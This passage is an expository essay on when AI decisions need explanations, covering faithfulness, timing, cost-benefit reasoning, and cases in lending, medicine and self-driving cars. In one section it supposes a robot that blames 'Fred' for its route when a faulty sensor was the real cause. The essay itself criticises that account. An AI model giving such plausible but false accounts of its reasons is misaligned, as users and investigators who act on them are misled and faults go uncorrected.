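# When AI decisions need an explanation: always, on request, or only when something must be reviewed

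## What it means for an AI decision to be explained, and when

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, understandable to the person who receives it, of how particular inputs led to that decision. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops ways to produce such explanations. It exists because many AI models (programs that learn their rules from past examples) contain millions of numerical settings, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading them. People who build, use and regulate these systems disagree about when an explanation is due: with every decision, when someone asks, when something has gone wrong, or never.

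In a scenario from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, a bank uses a model to predict a risk score for each customer and grants credit if the score is below 0.5. Suppose an applicant scores 0.62 and the bank turns her down. She will want to know the main reasons and what she could change. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes what other people want to know in a case much like hers. The bank clerk wants to check whether the recommendation is sound, perhaps by looking at similar customers. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. A regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves and whether it complies with the law.

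If she sues, the court also needs an explanation. *IEEE P7001*, which describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, gives lawyers and expert witnesses their own levels of transparency, separate from those for users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. The bank may prefer to give the court a flattering account rather than a true one, a problem the clerk mostly doesn't have. *The explanation dialogues* assumes that the bank explains voluntarily and truthfully, which a judge can't do.

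### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, offer definitions precise enough to keep these demands apart. Call the learned algorithm *L*. It comes from a set of training records *R* (past loans), each with values for a set of features *F* (income, debts, age), and from the labels *T* that it must learn to predict (repaid or defaulted). An interpretation *I* is a function that takes all of this and returns some representation of the logic in *L*. The explanation *E* is what the user understands by means of it:

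$$E = I(L(R \times F, T))$$

Things can go wrong in two places here, between *I* and the algorithm and between *I* and the person. Faithfulness is the degree to which the logic in *I* matches the logic in *L*. A faithful explanation, then, matches how the system actually reached its decision and does not merely sound plausible. Explicitness is how readily the intended user understands *I*. A printout of every number in the credit model would be perfectly faithful and useless to the applicant. "We refused you because of your debts" is as explicit as anyone could wish, and it may be false. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve the word "transparent" for cases with both properties, such as a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. (A tree with hundreds of branches is still faithful, but few people could follow it.)

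The owner of an opaque system, or "black box", can list its calculations, but they are too numerous or too unlike human concepts to show why it made a decision. Opacity is different from secrecy. If a bank hides a simple formula, its system is confidential, and a court could order the bank to disclose the formula, but disclosure would not make an opaque model understandable.

A justification is a reason to accept a decision as right, whether or not it describes how the system reached that decision. The bank might tell the judge that people with debts like the applicant's default twice as often as others. That could be true, and a good reason to refuse her, even if the model didn't use her debts to score her. Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that one can generate justifications even for a system that nobody can interpret. In a dispute, a justification can therefore help the judge decide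 whether the refusal was correct, but it can't show whether the model used, say, the applicant's ethnicity.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers a single outcome, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behavior across all outcomes. The applicant needs a local explanation and the regulator mostly needs a global one. Neither is a good substitute for the other. For example, knowing that the model generally weighs debt heavily doesn't tell the applicant whether debt was the reason for her refusal.

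None of this vocabulary is settled. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that only 56 defined explainability, even implicitly. Its own strict definition requires an explanation of behavior to name the important features, at least one reason and the steps of the behavior itself, so a ranking of features by importance alone does not qualify. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) starts with a looser definition of an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of the thing explained, in a given context and for a given goal. By the end, the paper also requires that the information be "provably correct" and that its contribution be measurable.

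The tighter version seems a mistake for cases like the loan. It suits systems that engineers built from formal models, where an explanation can be proved correct against the model. That usually isn't possible for an opaque credit model, so almost nothing the bank could tell the applicant would count as even a bad explanation. It is more useful to count unfaithful explanations as explanations, and then ask how faithful a given one is.

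### Whether, when made, when delivered

Writers on the subject often treat three separate questions as one: whether the bank can explain the refusal, when its software generates the explanation, and when the applicant gets to read it.

Leue and colleagues list ability and timing as separate requirements. A system must be able to produce an explanation, and it should be able to adapt when it provides one. A system can meet the first requirement without anyone seeing an explanation. Beyer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposed scale, which runs from Level 0 (no explainability) to Level 5 (everything explainable to everyone, including hypothetical cases). At Level 1, users can get an explanation. At Level 2, the system recognizes behavior that calls for an explanation and provides one unasked. No working system in their review got past Level 2, and a system that only answers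 requests is at Level 1 at best. The scale measures how much the system does on its own, not what a bank ought to do, and a bank might have excellent reasons to stay at Level 1.

Generation and delivery are easier to confuse, because authors use "before", "during" and "after" to describe both. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, classifies explanations by whether the system produces them before, during or after execution. Rosenfeld and Richardson classify them by whether the user sees them before, during or after the task. A system can produce an explanation months before the user sees it. The bank's software might work out the reasons in March, in the same second as the score, and the applicant might first read them in June.

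### Five arrangements

With those questions apart, there are five things the bank could do.

- It could give an explanation with every decision, so that successful applicants get one too.
- It could give a triggered explanation, which goes out without a request once a set event occurs. Here the event is a refusal; for a car it might be an accident.
- It could give an explanation on request, only when the applicant, the clerk or an authority asks.
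- It could keep a decision record and nothing more: the stored inputs, model version, settings and outputs from which someone could examine the decision later.
- It could do none of these.

If a system explains every decision, the explanation is there whenever somebody needs it, but Beyer and colleagues note that users faced with a steady stream may overlook the parts that matter. The simplest way to reduce that stream is to explain decisions only when people ask. Explanations can also be triggered automatically, for example by anomalies in the system's behavior or its input. Both methods can miss decisions that need explaining. People ask only if they suspect there is something to ask about, and an applicant who gets her loan at a worse rate than she deserved may never suspect it. Automatic triggers cover only the events that a designer foresaw.

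Unlike the others, a decision record is not itself an explanation. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues do not count systems that only log their behavior as self-explaining, though they think such systems could become so with relatively little extra effort. That may be true of a system with readable rules, but it seems optimistic for an opaque model, because even with a complete record of inputs and outputs, someone still has to work out why those inputs led to those outputs.

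A single decision can fall under several arrangements at once, because different people receive different explanations. The clerk might see reasons beside every score, while the applicant gets a letter only if the bank refuses her and the regulator gets an analysis only on request. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) similarly divides explanations by time and recipient. Data scientists need them during design and testing, a doctor before making a diagnosis, and a police officer before acting on an alert. Somebody supervising an aircraft's navigation system needs one while it is changing course, and a citizen contesting a decision needs one afterwards, usually with more time to study it. Whether a system provides explanations on request therefore depends on the recipient.

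### What "on demand" can mean

Even when it is clear who the explanation is for, "on demand" can mean either that the system generates the explanation when someone asks or that it generated the explanation earlier and shows it on request.

Explanation on request goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from rules that human specialists had supplied. A user of the medical program MYCIN could type WHY or HOW during a consultation. The program then assembled an answer from a "history tree" of goals and rules that it recorded throughout the consultation, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*.

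*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that a self-driving car may not need to explain every turn to its passengers, but that after an accident the authorities may need to know what it did and why. It proposes that the car keep a log of its actions *along with explanations for each decision*. The car would then explain every decision in the log, even though nearly all of these explanations would go unread and passengers might see one only on request, or never.

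To explain a decision when someone asks later, the bank needs the original inputs and the model as it stood on the day. If it uses a retrained model, it will be explaining a decision that a different model made. An explanation recorded at the time of the decision avoids this problem, but it answers only the question its designer had in mind. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers the question of why one outcome occurred rather than one or more others. The stored explanation may cover why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her. If she wants to know why it didn't offer her a smaller sum instead, someone has to go back to the model.

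### Before and after what?

The words "before" and "after" are more ambiguous than "on demand" because they can refer either to the timeline of the model, which its developers train and then put to use, or to the timeline of a single decision.

The technical terms "ante-hoc" and "post hoc" can refer to timing relative to either a model's training or a single decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes post hoc methods as ones people apply after training the model, and ante-hoc methods as ones that build in explainability during training or design. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes post hoc explanations as coming after the model has made a decision. Leue and colleagues use both terms only in relation to a single event, so "ante-hoc" means before the event happens. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) criticizes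 this kind of inconsistency.

The cleanest remedy is to tie the terms to the model's life and use ordinary words for the decision. A built-in explanation is one that people read from a model whose developers designed or trained it to be understandable or to output its reasons. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone applies to a model after its training. Either can then come before, during or after a given decision, as the loan shows:

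| | Before the refusal | While the clerk is deciding | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | The bank publishes the small decision tree it uses | The clerk follows the applicant's path through the tree | A court retraces that path a year later |
| Post hoc | The bank publishes a separate program's summary of its opaque model | A separate program shows the clerk which features raised the score | An expert runs such a program on the stored application |

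Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) observe in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that an explanation given before a decision can logically cover only how the system works in general, since the reasons for a particular decision don't exist yet. In their example of automated credit scoring, the provider can tell a customer in advance what types of data the system considers, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. It can tell her only afterwards what her score was, which data counted in her case and with what weights. They make an exception for simple or linear models that the provider discloses fully, because the customer can then in principle predict the reasons for her own result before she applies.

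Leue and colleagues have put the single-decision timeline into symbols. Let $t_X$ be the time of the event that someone wants explained and $t_E$ the time of the explanation. Then there are three cases:

- before: $t_E < t_X$
- during: $t_E = t_X$
- after: $t_E > t_X$

In their running example, a man called Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart coffee machine, fails and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still being cleaned, so $t_E > t_X$. Their definition allows the explaining system (the app) to differ from the explained system (the machine), but they call a system self-explainable only when the two are the same. The delay can be long. Beyer and colleagues divide later explanations into post-action explanation, which comes slightly late but still in time to be useful, and forensic explanation, the retrospective analysis of, for example,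 a complex failure that no snapshot would reveal.

Applying the definition requires specifying what *X* is. In another of the paper's examples, a traffic management system tells a passenger named Alice that roadworks have slowed her usual route, and her autonomous car then switches to a faster one. The explanation comes before *X* if *X* is the change of route, but after *X* if *X* is the decision to change. A reason for a particular action can therefore arrive "in advance" without contradicting Wachter and her coauthors.

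The single symbol $t_E$ also does not distinguish between making an explanation and delivering it. Bob's app might have composed its message when the order failed, or much later. Let $t_G$ be the time the explanation is generated, $t_D$ the time it is delivered, and $t_Q$ the time somebody asks for it. An explanation produced on request has $t_Q \le t_G \le t_D$, and one made earlier and stored has $t_G < t_Q \le t_D$. When the applicant asks in June about a refusal in March, both kinds of explanation are delivered after the event, so the three-case definition puts them in the same class.

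## How the need for an explanation depends on the application

People make most of their decisions without telling anyone why, and usually nobody asks. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, tried to work out when society does insist on reasons, so that AI systems could face the same demands. The group included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They start from the fact that explanations aren't free, because someone who is busy explaining can't do other useful work. They conclude that society considers a decision-maker obliged to explain when three conditions hold:

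- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses his own money owes nobody an account of his strategy, but one who loses a client's money may well owe the client an account.
- There is value in knowing whether the decision was a mistake. Usually this means that someone could get compensation, or that future decisions could improve. If a gambler wins a round of roulette, the casino has no recourse and the situation won't repeat itself, so there is no point in asking why he bet as he did.
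- There is some reason to believe that a mistake has occurred or will occur.

A decision can arouse suspicion because of its inputs, its outcome or the decision-maker's incentives. The inputs are suspicious when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, which seems irrelevant, or when a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report, which matters. The outcome alone can be suspicious, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers or a self-driving car veers off an empty road. Incentives can be grounds for suspicion even when nothing else looks wrong. Company directors, for example, can profit at their shareholders' expense, so society may want boards to explain their decisions publicly and in advance.

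Doshi-Velez and her coauthors treat the need for an explanation as a matter of degree. People may demand an explanation on weak evidence of a mistake if the injury is serious and a court could easily redress it. They may also demand one over a minor harm if the evidence is strong. US civil law follows roughly the same pattern. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can redress, and then produce some evidence of wrongdoing, before the defendant must offer an innocent explanation.

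### Doctors, judges, juries and manufacturers

The human cases that Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss fit these conditions unevenly, and the misfits are informative.

Newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't, because beginners make more mistakes and an experienced doctor's time is worth more. The rule makes sense even when nobody suspects that a particular diagnosis is wrong. So "some reason to believe that a mistake has occurred" has to include a high background rate of mistakes.

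A judge can rule on a motion for a hearing with little or no explanation, but has to explain a criminal sentence even if no one has complained about it, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. Suspicion of an error therefore can't be a strict precondition for requiring an explanation. Requiring one before any suspicion arises seems right when the stakes are very high and the affected person has no other good way to find out that something went wrong.

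The opposite happens with juries. A verdict can ruin someone's life, an appeal could in principle correct it, and there may be good reason to doubt it, yet no court can compel jurors to say why they believed a witness. Some defend this rule on the grounds that jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to legally correct ones. Others argue that challenges to jury reasoning would weaken confidence in trials and overburden the legal system. Doshi-Velez and her coauthors think that AI systems don't need this protection because they feel no social pressure. That addresses the concern about popular verdicts but not the burden on the courts, which might be greater for a system that makes a million decisions a year than for a jury that makes one.

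Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate a person injured by its badly designed product, regardless of how anyone arrived at the design. Even though the harm and the mistake are plain, the injured person has no legal use for an explanation, because she is compensated without one. If a legislature made the makers of self-driving cars strictly liable for crashes, victims would need explanations much less than they do now, but safety investigators would need them just as much to prevent further crashes. The value of an explanation therefore depends on what its recipient could do with it, and a change in the law can alter that without any change in the technology.

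### Systems that need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system doesn't need to explain its decisions in two cases. The first is when unacceptable results would have no significant consequences. The second is when the problem is so well studied, and the solution so well validated in real use, that people trust the system even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

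Failures in collision avoidance have extremely serious consequences, so it can be exempt from explanation only because of its validation. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, combines the two exemptions. Its examples, mail sorting and movie recommendations, are problems that are well known *and* have no strong consequences. Collision avoidance would lose its exemption if both criteria were required. Requiring only one is more plausible, because if engineers have tested a system thoroughly under the conditions in which pilots use it, explaining each maneuver would catch very few mistakes.

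But good test results don't always amount to validation in this sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to "incompleteness" in how the problem is formulated, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. A lender who wants a fair model may be unable to define "fair", or may protect certain groups but miss a bias he hadn't considered. A clinical system might appear to control cholesterol well because its designers never considered whether patients would stick to the treatment. In such cases the test measures the wrong thing, so an explanation might reveal a fault that a high score can't.

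Rosenfeld and Richardson sort systems by whether an explanation is not helpful, beneficial or critical, which they say depends on how a person and the system share control. An explanation doesn't help an operator who is steering a robot remotely. They think it also doesn't help when a fully autonomous system's reasons are obvious, such as when it recommends products by a well-established method. Explanations are critical between these two extremes, where the system supports a person who has to act. A tutoring system has to give hints that the student can follow, and a rescue worker facing a life-or-death decision needs to know whether to accept the system's advice. An explanation is merely beneficial if the system would work at peak efficiency without it.

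This scale is useful for designers, but it measures need by whether the task gets done. By that standard, the explanation that lets a lawyer check a credit model for bias isn't critical, because the model scores applicants just as efficiently without it. A refused applicant would still consider that explanation critical. Similarly, a self-driving car that needs no explanation in normal driving will need one after it hits someone. So it is better to assign a level to each combination of system, recipient and purpose than to the system as a whole.

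### An illustrative inequality

The conditions are easier to apply, and to argue with, in the form of an inequality. The following one is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Explain a decision if

$$q \times r \times H > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the decision is a mistake, *r* is the chance that an explanation would get the mistake corrected, *H* is the harm that the correction would avoid, and *c* is the cost of the explanation. *H* stands for the effect on other people, *r* for the value in knowing, and *q* for the grounds for suspicion.

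Suppose *r* = 0.1, *H* = 100 and *c* = 2. For a routine decision with a 2% chance *q* of being wrong, *qrH* is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2, a tenth of *c*. If something suspicious raises *q* to 30%, *qrH* becomes 3, and the explanation is worth having. The threshold is *q* = 20%, where *qrH* equals *c*.

These variables account for the human cases fairly well. Experience lowers a doctor's *q* and raises *c*. For the casino, *r* is zero. For jury reasoning, *c* is large and consists mostly of damage to the courts. For a criminal sentence, *H* is very large, and with the other numbers as above, an explanation is worth giving even at *q* = 2% once *H* exceeds 1,000.

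Now suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 (2%) are mistakes, and that 100 of the decisions look suspicious and each have a 30% chance of being wrong. Explaining all 10,000 would bring benefits of 2,000 at a cost of 20,000. Explaining only the suspicious ones would bring benefits of 300 at a cost of 200. On these numbers, explanation on request is the better policy, but it leaves 170 of the 200 mistakes unexamined because nobody questioned those decisions.

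That result depends heavily on *c*. If the total cost of producing each explanation with software and having someone read it were 0.1, it would be worthwhile to explain everything. Much of the disagreement over "always" and "on request" therefore depends on what explanations cost, including the reader's time.

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, also argue that explanations are worth requiring only when the total benefits to society exceed the costs. They list seven kinds of cost: designing the explanation function, losing predictive accuracy, creating and storing logs, exposing trade secrets, conflicting with other policies such as security, constraining the decision-maker in future cases, and slowing innovation. Because many of these are hard to measure, they suggest scoring each as low, medium or high.

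Several of these costs, like the benefits, depend on the application. If a bank explains how it detects money laundering, criminals can learn to avoid detection. A bank that has to use explainable models may also catch fewer criminals. Beaudouin and her coauthors cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that existing controls lead to the seizure of less than 1% of that money, so even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive. Disclosure is less risky for a credit model, although applicants might try to game it too.

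Explaining an AI system's decisions also takes earlier planning than explaining a person's. A doctor can usually say months later why she made a diagnosis, so people can wait until they want an explanation to decide whether it is worth the effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems don't automatically store what a later explanation requires, so their designers have to decide in advance. The lender in the example gains 100 by explaining only suspicious decisions, so it should build the capacity to do so only if that costs less than 100. For a system that makes very few decisions, building that capacity may never be worthwhile unless each decision matters a great deal.

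The costs and benefits also fall on different people. The bank pays *c*, while the applicant avoids *H*. A bank that considers only its own costs and benefits might refuse to explain even when the inequality holds by a wide margin, which is one reason people want rules instead of leaving the choice to the bank.

### What suspicion and correction depend on

In practice nobody knows *q* for a single decision, so people judge whether they need an explanation by how much the decision surprises them. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people expect an explanation when someone's behavior doesn't fit their model of that person, even if the behavior is correct, as when a toddler makes the best possible chess move. People also ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, according to the same book.

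*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes a method for household robots whose software represents what the robot believes and intends. The method marks the actions in a robot's plan that are likely to surprise a particular user, and generates an explanation before the robot carries them out. For example, if one person has told the robot to clean the kitchen, another who didn't hear the order may wonder why it is heading there, so only the second person needs an explanation.

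This design is sensible for a household robot, where the aim is to prevent confusion, but it would be a poor way to find mistakes. The robot surprises someone while doing exactly what it should, whereas a biased credit model may refuse people without surprising anyone, perhaps because they have come to expect it. People may also ask for fewer explanations as they come to trust a system, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

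The value of *r* is just as uncertain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of an explanation as the improvement it brings to the expected quality of a specified decision. They then prove that, for an ideal reasoner, this value is zero. Let *X* be the features of a case, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* the explanation, and let *R* be the best expected performance of someone who has the information in the subscript. Then

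$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The reason is that a program computes *Z* from *X* and *Ŷ*, so *Z* can't contain anything about the world that they don't. An explanation helps only because real people fail to extract everything from the data in front of them. (The proof assumes a recipient who has all the data and knows how they relate to the outcome. A refused applicant has neither advantage, so an explanation can tell her something new.)

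The same framework gives a ceiling on how much an explanation could help. Guo and colleagues consider a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for not ordering one. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that someone who used the patient's data perfectly would score about 0.12 more than someone who ignored it and always made the same choice, an improvement of roughly 25%. No explanation of the model's prediction can add more than that. Because the ceiling depends only on the decision, one can calculate it before building anything and drop the project if the ceiling is low.

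Actual gains may fall well short of it. Guo and his coauthors cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement in decision quality from explanations. That is a reason to set *r* low when the explanation goes to someone deciding with an AI system's help. It is much weaker evidence about an applicant who uses an explanation to contest a refusal, because the studies covered a different use.

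### When a plausible account is enough

A mistake can also go uncorrected because the explanation is false. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) ask how much false explanations matter in different applications. They describe explanations along three dimensions.

*Source* is where the information in the explanation comes from. An "introspective" explanation comes from the process that produced the decision and preserves the meaning of that process's steps. A "post-hoc rationalisation" comes from somewhere else, such as a program that monitors the system from outside and has no more information than any other observer. The two are ends of a continuum.

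*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An "attribute" explanation covers how the system used the features of the case, or at least which ones it used. A "model" explanation also covers how the system came to use them that way, from its training data and background knowledge. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation might highlight the parts of the image that led to the mistake, while a model explanation might indicate where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix the problem.

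*Scope* is the range of decisions covered. A "justification" explanation concerns a specific decision or group of decisions, and a "teaching" explanation concerns the system's behavior beyond them, as in an answer to "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" (Their "justification" is an explanation of a particular decision, and needn't give a reason to accept it as right.)

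For the user of a service robot, Sheh and Monteath don't insist on an introspective source. The robot has done something that doesn't fit the user's mental model of it, and the explanation should help her feel comfortable with the robot and use it better. They think an account she is likely to understand and accept may even be better than a true one, provided that it fits what she is likely to see the robot do. Usually the account needs only attribute depth. An exception is a robot that learns as it goes. If someone asks why it went the long way around the building, it might answer that Fred told it to go that way last week, which is a model explanation because it refers to what the robot learned earlier.

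For forensic and compliance work, including self-driving car crashes, privacy and ethics, they demand the true reason for the decision. An outsider's reconstruction may match everything the system has done so far and still have little to do with the fault. It may therefore fail to predict what the system will do in a new situation, and the reader may have no way to tell. They add that explanations for this kind of work can be harder to read, because investigators are willing to put in the effort.

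In their passage on forensic work, Sheh and Monteath reverse their own definitions of scope and depth, calling for a *scope* of "model" and a *depth* of "justification" or "teaching". By their definitions, forensic work requires explanations with an introspective source, model depth, and a scope of either justification or teaching.

The distinction between the two kinds of application is sound, but the robot should have less freedom to give explanations that are merely plausible. Suppose the robot took the long way because a faulty sensor reported an obstacle, and it blames Fred because that sounds reasonable. The user will ask Fred to change his instructions, and the robot will keep taking the long way. A plausible account is good enough only while nobody acts on its details. Once someone relies on it to fix something, a false account brings *r* close to zero, even in a living room. Nobody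 can tell in advance, either, which of a robot's movements will lead to an injury and an investigation.

### Medicine

Medicine shows how much the need can vary within one field. Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, propose four classes of medical application: self-explainable, semi-explainable, non-explainable and new-patterns discovery. The class guides whether users require a local explanation (of one patient or sample), a global one (of a whole group of patients or dataset), or both. To support the classification they offer a mathematical formula with three factors:

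- the robustness of the evaluation protocol;
- the variability of expert observations, or how much specialists differ in what they see;
- the dimensionality of the application's representation, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe a case.

The first factor resembles the exemption for well-validated systems. The second is a good addition because, where specialists disagree about what a scan shows, there is no settled answer to check a model against, so high measured accuracy means less. But none of the three factors measures how badly a mistake would harm a patient, or what anyone could do about it. The formula can at most indicate how hard it is to check a system without explanations, which is only one consideration in deciding whether explanations are worth having.

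Clinicians mention other factors. In the interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a pediatric nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a system assigns a patient to a bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. A senior nurse thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff because they are still learning. Under the rule for newly graduated doctors, beginners also have to give more explanations to their colleagues.

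Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, describes a case in which he thinks clinicians need no explanation. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), he considers a model that predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours. By then it is too late to intervene medically, and the staff need to call the family. For that, they only have to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times it made such a prediction.

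An explanation could even do harm here. Shah cites a published model that predicted deaths in hospital from facts such as a visit from a priest. Such a visit is an excellent sign that people expect a death, though it doesn't cause one. Clinicians who saw this reason might dismiss an accurate prediction and fail to make the call.

The argument works because of what the staff do with the alert. If it is wrong, a family makes a distressing trip to the hospital, which is far less bad than missing a death. If the hospital instead used the alert to decide whom to move out of intensive care, the model's reliance on the priest would matter very much. The model would be repeating a judgment the staff had already made, and patients they had wrongly given up on would lose their last chance. The argument also requires Shah's premise that it is too late to intervene. If the patient were dying of a drug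 error that a doctor could still reverse, the cause would be the most useful thing to know.

This explains an apparent conflict with the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* contrasts a system that sorts customer complaints for a luxury retailer with one that triages patients in a critical care unit, and assigns a much lower "explanatory burden" to the retailer's. Shah's alert might run in the same critical care unit and yet need less explanation than the triage system, because the alert leads to a phone call, while triage decides who gets treated first. Labels like "healthcare" or "high-risk" are therefore too coarse to determine how much explanation a system needs.

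### Five applications compared

The table compares the mortality alert with four other applications. The timings are rough, and where several people need explanations, the table lists only the most important.

| Application | Who needs an explanation | Why | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Usually nobody; now and then a curious viewer | To get better suggestions | Whenever the viewer asks |
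| 24-hour mortality alert | Developers; ward staff need a track record instead | To find faults such as reliance on a priest's visit | During testing, before the ward uses it |
| Tutoring system | The student | To learn how to do the next step | Within seconds, while working on the problem |
| Loan refusal | The applicant; the clerk, if one decides | To contest the refusal or improve her chances; to check the score | With the refusal or soon after it; for the clerk, before the decision |
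| Crashed self-driving car | Investigators, courts and the manufacturer | To assign blame and prevent the next crash | Over weeks or months, if the necessary data survive |

Film recommenders are the standard example of a system that needs no explanation, and Beaudouin and colleagues use Netflix as theirs. They are surely right about viewers, who at worst waste an evening on a bad film. A small studio whose films the system never recommends has more at stake, and would have a much better case for asking how it ranks them.

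The tutoring system doesn't fit the three conditions at all. The student has no reason to suspect a mistake by the system, and there may not be one. She needs the explanation because learning is the purpose of the exercise. The inequality leaves this out, since everything on its left side passes through the correction of a mistake. To cover tutoring, and also scientific work in which researchers study a model to learn about nature, one would have to add a separate benefit *b*:

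$$q \times r \times H + b > c$$

For a tutoring system, *b* is nearly the whole value of the product. The explanation should also be immediate, because a hint that arrives after the lesson is of little use.

People agree most often that an explanation is due when a loan is refused. Even Shah, who accepts an unexplained mortality alert, thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a loan, bail or a job interview. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system if it can then verify that the system doesn't discriminate.

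Suspicion is a weak basis for this, however, because lenders refuse many people for good reasons. A refusal alone is hardly evidence of a mistake, so *q* may stay well below the level at which an explanation is worth giving. The argument from criminal sentencing is stronger. The applicant can't tell whether the bank used a wrong income figure or a forbidden characteristic until she has some account of its reasons. If the bank waits for her to show grounds for suspicion, it is asking for information that only it can supply. That favors explaining every refusal at least briefly, without a request, and leaving the detailed account for those who contest it.

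For the crashed car, every term on the left of the inequality is large. A car that leaves an empty road has almost certainly made a mistake, someone may be dead, and thousands of other cars may be running the same software, so one correction could prevent many crashes. Investigators can take their time, and they need a faithful account with model depth because they want to know where else the software will fail.

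Different people may need very different explanations from the same car. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a driver supervising a semi-autonomous car as it approaches a cyclist. She only needs to know that the car hasn't recognized the cyclist and that she has to intervene, but she needs to know it immediately. Details that would later help an investigator would only slow her down. Even people watching an ordinary drive need explanations only some of the time. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for each of 1,103 driving videos, to study how the need varies with the traffic situation and the type of driver.

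## Explanations built in during training and explanations produced afterwards

Whether a bank can explain a refusal faithfully depends largely on what its developers did before they trained the model. A built-in explanation requires them to use a model that people can understand or to collect extra labels in advance. Post hoc methods let them wait until somebody asks for an explanation, but that explanation can misrepresent how the model works.

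### Small trees and scorecards

The simplest way to build in an explanation is to use a model small enough to read. A scorecard, for example, adds up points for a few facts about a person. Suppose a bank uses the following one, with invented numbers, and approves anyone who scores 1 or more:

$$\text{score} = 2 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1.5 \times \text{missed payments}$$

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars a year. An applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the bank refuses her. The bank doesn't need a second program to explain the refusal, because it uses the formula to decide.

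People have written scorecards by hand for about a century. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how a computer can find small models from data instead. It looks for the model *f* that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the *n* past cases that the model gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules or scored items. The constant λ is the penalty for each rule or scored item. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

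The search is hard because there are so many possible models, but an algorithm called CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list of rules for criminal justice data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On that data, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system widely used in US courts that takes more than 130 factors.

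### Models that predict named concepts first

A small model is readable only if its inputs mean something to people. Income does, but the pixels of an X-ray don't. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, get around this by splitting the model in two. One part, *g*, looks at the image *x* and predicts a list of concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The other part, *f*, sees only those concepts and predicts how severe the arthritis is:

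$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The training data must include the correct value of every concept for every image. Developers can then train the two parts in any of three ways:

- independently, with *f* learning from the true concepts;
- in sequence, with *f* learning from the concepts that *g* predicts;
- jointly, minimizing a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and the errors in the final answer.

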